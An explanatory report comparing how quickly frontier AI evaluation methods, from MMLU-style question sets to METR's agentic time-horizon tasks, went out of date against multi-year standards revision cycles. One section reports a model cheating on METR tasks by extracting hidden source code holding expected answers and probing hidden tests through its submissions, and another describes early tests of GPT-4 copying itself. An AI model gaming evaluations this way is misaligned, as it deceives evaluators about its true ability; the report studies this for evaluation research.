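# How fast frontier AI evaluation changed between 2022 and 2026, compared with how fast technical standards are revised

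## What is being compared: AI evaluations and technical standards

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. Evaluations matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, because a developer cannot tell from a model's design alone what it will be able to do. A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements or methods that a recognised standards body adopts by consensus and vote. Standards allow a bank card to work in a foreign cash machine, and toy makers follow them to keep sharp edges off toys.

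Governments have begun to require tests of AI models by law, but laws rarely contain a test method, so regulators usually look to standards for one. Between 2022 and 2026, the leading organisations in the field changed how they test models considerably, while standards bodies kept to revision cycles that last years. It is therefore an open question whether a test method can stay current for as long as a standard stays in force.

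### What an evaluation is for, and who runs it

A developer about to release a new model needs to know whether it could help someone do serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes testing practice at the industry body's member AI companies, lists the main concerns as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that carry out AI research on their own. Several companies have published safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without extra safeguards. One example is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use a CBRN weapon. Companies evaluate a new model to see whether it has any of these abilities, and use the results to decide whether to add safeguards, tighten security or hold the model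 back.

Testing tends to start with methods that need few resources and move to those that need many. The developer can first compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe. If the new model is broadly weaker, it may need no further testing. If it is stronger, specialists identify a missing skill that now holds would-be attackers back, such as laboratory technique, and test whether the model supplies it. If no such obstacle remains, the developer can safely simulate a large part of the attack and measure how far novices get with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum adds that real assessments are less orderly and may run several steps at once.

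Governments need much the same information to judge risks to national security and decide what to require of developers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works with American developers to evaluate frontier models, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST has also launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen before, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

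The rest of the field consists of independent evaluators, often called third-party evaluators, such as METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests how well models carry out long tasks. *Best Practice* (2026) gives these evaluators guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The network reasons that businesses and governments will need outside measurement before they can decide how to adopt AI.

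### Four kinds of practice

A static question set is a fixed list of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. A well-known example is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects. Question sets are inexpensive to run, but they become less useful over time through saturation (the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them) or contamination (the questions or answers appear in a model's training data).

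In an agentic task, the model uses tools, such as a computer terminal, over many steps, and the evaluator scores the outcome. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which is scored on whether a reservation exists in the database, even if the agent says the flight is booked. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks, models repair real faults from software projects.

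A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. The people without the model may still have ordinary internet search, so that the trial measures what the model adds to the tools people already have. These trials take longer than automated tests and need human experts, but the Frontier Model Forum regards their evidence of risk as closer to real conditions.

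Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get the best performance a model is capable of. An evaluator can put more or less of it into any of the other kinds of test. Much of the effort goes into the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that weak elicitation leaves abilities hidden, and that elicitation fitted too closely to one test also misrepresents what the model can do.

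### What a technical standard is, and why a regulator may rely on one

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" (ISO, *Consumers and Standards*). Consensus means that no important party maintains its opposition on a point of substance, though it need not mean unanimity. A standard may set limits for a product, describe a test method, set out how a company should organise its management, or contain only advice.

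ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. According to ISO, each member chooses which of the organisation's more than 250 technical committees to join, and whether to vote or only observe and comment. The experts on the committees are mostly practitioners from the relevant field. The IEC covers electrical technology and gives each national committee one vote. A joint committee of ISO and the IEC handles information technology, including AI.

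In Europe the corresponding bodies are the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), two private non-profit organisations with national members in 34 countries. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, every member must adopt a finished European Standard as its own national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. One vote can therefore change the national standards in 34 countries, which helps to explain why the members take care over it.

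Standards are voluntary until a law refers to them. Regulators often refer to them because a parliament can require a machine to be safe but is badly placed to write the test. In European product law, legislation therefore sets "essential requirements" and standards bodies supply the technical detail, according to *European standards*, a guide from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. Thirty percent of European standards directly support EU directives, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC*. World Trade Organization rules also encourage regulators to use standards, because they oblige governments to base their technical regulations on international standards as far as they can.

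Harmonised standards also benefit companies. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, and an authority that doubts the company's compliance has to prove its case, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

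How a law cites a standard affects how fast new methods can reach the people who must comply. Lawmakers can cite a particular edition, or they can cite the standard without a date, in which case the latest edition applies. If the reference is dated, the old method remains binding after a committee revises the standard, until someone amends the law or the list that contains the reference. An undated reference removes that delay, but not the time the standards body takes to revise the standard.

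Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. This is difficult for frontier models because agreeing on a protocol takes time, and the state of the art changes in the meantime. The Act does not say what such an evaluation should consist of, and El Filali and Bedar find that American regulators also ask for testing but leave its content to industry.

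The harmonised standards now in draft cover high-risk AI systems, meaning systems that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the Commission's request for these standards leaves out the duties on general-purpose models. For those models, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice. A comparison between frontier evaluation and European standards is therefore partly a forecast of what would happen to a test method if a committee put it into a harmonised standard.

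### Four layers of a method

An evaluation method, like a driving test, consists of test items, software, a format and principles. These parts go out of date at different times.

The items in an AI evaluation are its individual questions or tasks, like the streets, junctions and manoeuvres an examiner picks for a driving test. Once every driving school in town has drilled its pupils on the same route, driving it without mistakes proves little. The examiner then needs a new route, but the rest of the test can stay the same.

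AI evaluators need two kinds of software. One is a program, such as UK AISI's Inspect, that gives the model its tasks, records its steps and grades the results. It is like the tablet a driving examiner uses to mark faults, which doesn't affect how the candidate drives. The other is a scaffold, through which the model works. A better scaffold can raise a model's score without any change to the model, just as parking sensors and an automatic gearbox can help a candidate drive better.

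A test's format is the kind of performance it requires. A driving test can take the form of a drive on public roads with an examiner in the passenger seat, or a written paper on the rules of the road. Formats for AI evaluations include static question sets, agentic tasks and human uplift trials. A format can outlast many routes and several generations of car. It fails when it cannot measure the ability in question, as when a written paper is used to test whether someone can join a motorway.

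The principles are the general rules for designing and running a test. In a driving test, the examiner should decide what to measure, keep the route secret from the candidate, mark everyone alike, and make the drive resemble the driving that the licence allows. The same rules could have been used to test coachmen. Elicitation belongs to two layers, because a particular scaffold is software, while the rule that an evaluator should make a serious effort to find a model's best performance is a principle.

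Some indirect evidence suggests that the layers age at different rates. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the exact question sets in use "evolve rapidly", but its criteria for a good set are general. A good set still separates stronger models from weaker ones, and its results hold up when the evaluator rewords the questions. Government evaluators show a similar pattern. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that members of the ten-member network, meeting in San Diego in 2025, agreed that evaluations need clear objectives, repeatable methods, quality checks and estimates of uncertainty. They did not agree on how flexible a report template should be, and they left open how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models. Agreement in one year does not prove that a principle will last, but very general text has lasted outside AI. The guide in which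 ISO/IEC (2004) fixed the vocabulary of standardisation was still in force, as a confirmed document, in 2026.

General requirements are harder to check, however. A rule that evaluators should "test thoroughly" would never need revision, but an inspector could not verify that it had been followed. The JRC accepts that a standard may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, and says standards should instead require providers to show that their chosen measures are appropriate. But it also warns against requirements that are too abstract or open, and notes that a document of pure guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity.

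Suppose a committee writes an evaluation method into a standard this year. How much of the method will still be good practice when the standard next comes up for revision, which at ISO means within five years? We can answer more precisely by considering each layer of the method separately. By then, the items may be worthless and the software superseded while the format is still useful, or the format may also be outdated, leaving only the principles.

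### Leading practice and ordinary practice

"Good practice" needs a reference point because evaluation practice changes at different speeds across the field. Leading practice is what the best-equipped developers, government institutes and independent evaluators do with the newest frontier models. Ordinary practice is what most companies do when they build or buy AI products. These companies may test whether a recent change broke something or which of several models suits a task, and neither test requires a simulated attack.

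El Filali and Bedar argue that most evaluation still relies on static question sets, aggregate scores and one-off tests, even as the systems being tested become agents. This is a judgement about the field rather than a count of companies, but official guidance is consistent with it. In January 2026 NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", and it asked readers of its draft guidance which of the practices it described were already established. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance on existing automated tests, which it chose because new evaluators will probably start with them. The guidance refers readers to other sources for agentic tasks and human uplift trials.

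This report compares standards only with leading evaluation practice, because the legal requirement to follow the state of the art applies to the developers of the most capable models. This choice makes evaluation appear to change faster than it does across the industry. A question set that no longer separates the top models may still separate the cheaper ones a hospital is choosing between, so a standard that includes it could remain useful to the hospital long after frontier evaluators have stopped using it.

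## How long static question sets stayed useful

In 2022, developers tested their best language models mainly with static question sets. The leading benchmarks (tests that many groups use to compare models) looked a lot like school exams.

### The benchmarks of 2022

The best-known static question set was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing exams, and sorted them into 57 subjects. An evaluator shows the model up to five solved examples and then a new question, and counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the smaller versions did no better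 than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, based partly on the results of strong exam candidates and partly on educated guesses.

MMLU's designers had already seen two benchmarks lose their usefulness. Models passed the human score on GLUE, a set of language exercises from 2018, within a year. They roughly matched people on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about a year after it was released. MMLU covered a much wider range of material, and its designers thought it likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

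BIG-bench was broader still. Anyone could submit a task, and the collection grew to more than 200, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). Each task had its own scoring rule, usually the share of correct answers. The organisers wanted to find abilities nobody had thought to test for. The large models of the day did poorly compared with human experts. TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans, was narrower. Its 817 questions each invite a common misconception, and it scored models on whether their answers were true.

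In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 42 scenarios, each a task in a given subject area and language. On 16 core scenarios they measured accuracy and six other qualities, including fairness, toxicity and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Until then, developers and researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of those core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues called HELM a "living benchmark" and planned to keep adding to it, so some designers already doubted in 2022 that a fixed list of questions would last.

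### How a question set stops working

A question set can fail in several ways, and more than one is usually at work.

Question sets saturate partly because every score carries some sampling error, since the questions are only a sample of those an evaluator could have asked. For a model that answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). If two models score about 90% on a set of 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the gap between them has a standard error of about 3 points if we treat the scores as independent. One model would have to lead by about 6 points before we could be 95% confident that it was better, and only 10 points remain above 90%. Larger sets can separate strong models for longer. On MMLU, which has 14,079 questions in its main test portion, a lead of about 0.7 points would be enough.

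Contamination means a score partly measures memory. MMLU was at risk from the start because its questions came from public websites that developers might also collect as training data. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that about 4.7 million benchmark samples had reached GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in parts that researchers had removed from real test questions, with suspicious accuracy. Outsiders rarely know what went into a model's training data, and Liang and colleagues admitted they had little idea how far contamination had distorted their own results.

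Errors in the answer key put the highest meaningful score below 100%. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of a set's 1,000 questions. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A weaker model could answer 931 of the 950 sound questions correctly and give the key's wrong answer on 20 of the faulty ones, perhaps because it had memorised them. It would score 95.1% and rank above the perfect model. The faulty questions can move a model's score by up to five points with no change in its ability, so a lead of a point or two near the top doesn't reliably show which model is better.

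For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The paper estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some questions had a wrong key, while others had two right answers, no right answer or unclear wording. A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would score about 93.5%. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions checked. One of the faulty questions was about preventing Ebola outbreaks and listed sending the American army to West Africa as an option.

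Removing the faulty questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from eighth place in virology to a tie for first among the ten models that Gema and colleagues compared. But only 43 sound questions remained in that sample, so a single answer separated first place from fifth. Deleting faulty questions makes a set more accurate but also smaller, and small sets saturate sooner. Gema and colleagues also noticed that in law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. They take this as possible evidence of memorisation, since the answers of a model that reasons well should not match a wrong answer key.

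Developers can also tune a model towards a test even if none of its questions leak. They can train it on similar material and on the answer format, and keep whichever changes raise the score. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, describe a typical symptom: models score well on a field's familiar benchmarks, then do much worse when a new one appears, although the new benchmark may simply be harder, as they acknowledge.

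Keeping the questions secret prevents direct leaks, but developers can still learn what kind of question to expect. Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in public and private benchmarks, but their sample had only four private ones, too few to show that secrecy is useless.

### From launch to near-ceiling scores

The length of a benchmark's useful life depends on what we count as its end. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, two and a half years after the benchmark's launch, and OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% in late 2024. The paper also reports that four strong models were within four points of each other by 2024, and puts MMLU's useful life at roughly four years. It gives GLUE about two years. Models passed the human score on GLUE within one year, but a test may still distinguish between models after they overtake people.

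The table compares MMLU with four newer question sets.

| Question set | Launch | Score at or near launch | Later score | Time from launch to later score | Change in the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 91.8% (o1, late 2024) | just over 4 years | none |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | about 39% (GPT-4) | 91.9% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | 2 years | none |
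| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 16 months | none; same version |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months | 50 problems at first, then a corrected set of 43 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | below 10% | 61.4% (September 2026) | 20 months | later score covers text-only questions |

For GPQA, Rein and colleagues asked specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write questions that a web search could not answer. Skilled people from other fields mostly failed to answer them, even with internet access. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions on which the specialists agreed most. Its later score differs from MMLU's by 0.1 points, which means little with so few questions, but models reached that level in about half the time they took on MMLU.

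ARC-AGI-2 uses puzzles to test reasoning rather than knowledge. Each puzzle gives the model a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since released ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive environments.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, published a corrected edition in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and declared Tier 4 saturated that September, as the outlet QbitAI reported. The two scores in the table come from different problem sets, so part of the rise could be due to the corrections, but most of it must have come from improvements in the models. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to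 get right, a perfect model would still have scored 58%, and the best model in July 2025 scored about 5%.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by specialists in many fields, has held up better. More than a year and a half after its launch, a score of 61.4% still left models room to improve. That score covers only the questions without images. The remaining room may be smaller than 39 points, because a model that answers correctly would lose points wherever the answer key is wrong.

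A popular recommendation is to make new tests extremely hard. El Filali and Bedar recommend that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch. They also cite a suggestion from Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, that the questions be so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam all started at or below 10%. The first two were close to exhausted within 16 months, but Humanity's Last Exam was not after 20. Starting with low scores may keep a test useful for longer, but we can't predict from them how much longer. Size could be part of the explanation, since Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions and the corrected Tier 4 has 43.

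### What studies of many benchmarks found

Five famous tests may not be typical, since a benchmark can become famous because models improved on it quickly. Larger samples are a useful check.

The largest study, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), predates the current generation of models. It covers 3,765 benchmarks for language and image tasks, gathered from a public repository of results. About half had results from at least three points in time. For 654 benchmarks with a longer record, Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of best scores by shape. In 378 curves (35%), scores soon came close to their highest level and then barely moved. Another 460 rose fairly steadily, and 241 stayed flat for a while before a sudden jump. A flat curve doesn't prove that models had reached the ceiling, because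 researchers may have lost interest in the test or the technology may have stalled. The jumps in the third group show that a stalled benchmark can become informative again.

Deveci and Ataman examined 52 benchmarks on which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had reported results, and counted a benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80%. By that rule, 27 were saturated and 25 were not. Of the 25 unsaturated benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025, 8 from 2024 and 2 from earlier years. Both of the older ones test how well models understand video.

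The 80% line is arbitrary, and GPT-4 crossed it on MMLU while the test could still distinguish between models. The sample also reflects developers' choices. They tend to drop a benchmark once they do well on it and adopt new ones where they can show progress, so we would expect the unsolved benchmarks in their reports to be young.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably, rather than when scores pass a fixed mark. To measure this for 60 text benchmarks, including a few agentic ones, they divided the gap between the scores of the first and fifth best models by the expected noise in that gap. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division. It is close to 1 when the scores are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks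 had an index of 0.7 or above, which they class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

That count depends heavily on the noise estimate. Suppose the best model scores 91% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 89%. To keep a few very large tests from dominating the results, the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so it treats this test as if it had 100. The expected noise is then about 4.2 points, R is 0.47, and the index is 0.80, which is high. If the formula used all 10,000 questions, the noise would be about 0.4 points and the index would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full question counts in their own data, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how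 many are saturated.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling. A benchmark where models cluster around 30% would therefore look as saturated as one where they cluster around 95%, even though progress at 30% might only have stalled temporarily.

Subject to those cautions, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats it as suggestive at most. The first figure is notably high, because we would expect very few of the youngest benchmarks to be saturated if new ones reliably stayed informative for several years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. It adds little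 independent support, because that statement summarises other people's work and language models did most of the report's drafting, under human review.

Akhtar and colleagues also examined which design choices help benchmarks resist saturation. Multiple-choice questions did no worse than free-response questions. Larger tests were less saturated, though this partly follows from how the index is defined, because more questions mean less expected noise. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age, and they cite ARC-AGI as an example. Scores on its second version had reached 92.5% by July 2026, which weakens the example, at least for that version.

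When a question set no longer separates models, its designers often keep the format and replace the questions. The new questions can separate models again, but scores on them can't be compared directly with earlier scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracked the best scores on major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025. It calls these benchmarks a "moving battery" of tests, because top scores passed 90% at a different time on each one, and that benchmark then stopped being informative.

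Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to link scores on MMLU to scores on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, using six models tested on both. In plain percentages, a one-point difference between models on MMLU corresponded to about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. On a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, scores on the two tests moved almost one for one. Six models are too few to settle which description is right, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from one-for-one would take about 23. Keeping the record continuous when a question set is replaced would therefore require running both sets on a few dozen models, both weak and strong, so that their scores on the old set still differ.

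## How agentic tasks replaced questions, and how they wore out

A high exam score does not show whether a model could complete a long task, such as breaking into a company's network, without help. By 2023, the best models could operate a computer if a program passed their commands to it, so evaluators began to give models tasks as well as questions.

### From one autonomy test to timed tasks

OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes one of the first such tests of a frontier model. ARC Evals, a small team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire money and set up copies of itself without human direction. The team let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included installing a language model on a new server and hiring a person through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The team concluded that the early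 version it tested was ineffective at replicating on its own. The test was closer to an expert's inspection than to a benchmark because it produced no score to compare with a later model's.

ARC Evals had become METR, a separate non-profit, by December 2023, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026). That month Megan Kinniment and colleagues at METR published a first set of twelve tasks in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The tasks ranged from simple file searches to projects that would take a skilled person much longer. The agents completed only the easiest. Other groups could now repeat the test, but twelve tasks made a coarse scale, and nobody had a principled way to measure how much harder one task was than another.

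METR's next two collections were larger or more demanding. RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering problems in machine learning, each of which METR rates at eight hours of human work. HCAST covers a wider range of software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined RE-Bench with 97 HCAST tasks that took people between one minute and 30 hours each, and 66 new tasks that took between one and 30 seconds each. In one of the shortest tasks, the model picks out the shell script from four file names. In an eight-hour task, it must make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

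### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues wanted a scale that could measure both very weak and very strong models and remain useful after models had saturated any particular benchmark, so they chose human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model itself works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

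METR first timed people on the tasks. It hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and gave them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no usable human times, so it used researchers' estimates.

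Next, each model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the probability p that the model succeeds at a task of length t:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

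Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. Fitting finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so one family doesn't dominate the result.

Suppose a model attempts a 15-minute task and a four-hour task ten times each. It succeeds eight times on the short task and twice on the long one, so its odds of success are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. On METR's curve, the logarithm of the odds equals β(ln h − ln t). We therefore need

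ln 4 = β(ln h − ln 15) and −ln 4 = β(ln h − ln 240).

Adding the two equations gives h = √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes, with β = 1. The model has a one-hour time horizon, although it was never tested on a one-hour task. If a reviewer rules that one of the two successes on the long task was invalid, leaving one success in ten, the horizon drops to about 44 minutes. A real fit uses far more tasks, but near the top of the range it can also depend on a handful of results.

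The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes in the original example. Kwa and colleagues found that real 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The models' 50% horizons ran from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon, because unusually easy or hard tasks would shift all the horizons in the same direction and affect the rate less.

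Later checks mostly support that judgement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, and counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

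However, equal steps on the time scale may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, rather than assuming the form of that relationship. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A smooth trend in time horizons can hide periods when the same proportional rise required much less improvement in AI.

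### How the measurement changed

METR replaced the first version of the test after ten months. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, dropping or changing 40% of the original set. Most of the changes to existing tasks corrected confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat. METR also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program, but the new tasks affected the results more than the new software did.

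The table shows how the estimates changed for six models.

| Model | First version (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up, so progress looked faster, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Costa compared seven models METR had measured on both versions and found that a doubling on the first corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the second. The margin of error is wide with only seven models, but an evaluator can't safely convert old values to new ones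 by multiplying them all by the same number.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting procedure. The procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For strong models, this moved the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier language models less.

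Later that month, METR (2026) examined how much other reasonable choices could change the results, particularly for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours was then the longest. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this excluded RE-Bench, on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the fall shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

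METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, yet its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and its confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction.

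Both problems are worse when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, because few failures remain to show where the curve should fall. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In the same update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The test could still measure weaker models, but it could no longer reliably measure the strongest ones. The update came 14 months after the first time horizon paper and just over three months after the release of Time Horizon 1.1.

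### Cheating and the limits of automatic scoring

An agent that controls a computer can sometimes pass a test without doing the work. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software.

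METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but that estimate is no safer than the other two, because it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks and its interval therefore ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

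A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. But it may have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure could understate its ability. Counting cheating as success measures the model's skill at getting past the scorer rather than its ability to do the task. METR, an independent evaluator, did not regard any of the three figures as robust. To judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, it relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, its developer.

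METR has since used different kinds of evidence. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested its capabilities on five tasks. One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested conceptual reasoning. METR had access to the model for ten business days. Five tasks cannot support the same kind of curve as 228, but METR was asking the narrower question of whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic.

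METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

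Open-ended tasks can test work that a program cannot grade, but they bring back human judgement, with its cost and disagreements. Longer tasks have a different drawback, because someone has to establish how long they take a person. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks that METR rated at eight hours or more. METR had human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Sixteen attempts at a 160-hour task, about a month of work, would take as much human time as all 800-odd attempts in the original study.

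Even that effort might not keep the test useful for much longer. Raising the reliable limit from 16 hours to 160 would allow about 3.3 more doublings. The best models would complete those doublings in about 14 months at the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated in January 2026, or in less than ten months at the 89-day doubling time it found when it counted only models since 2024.

### Test tasks and real work

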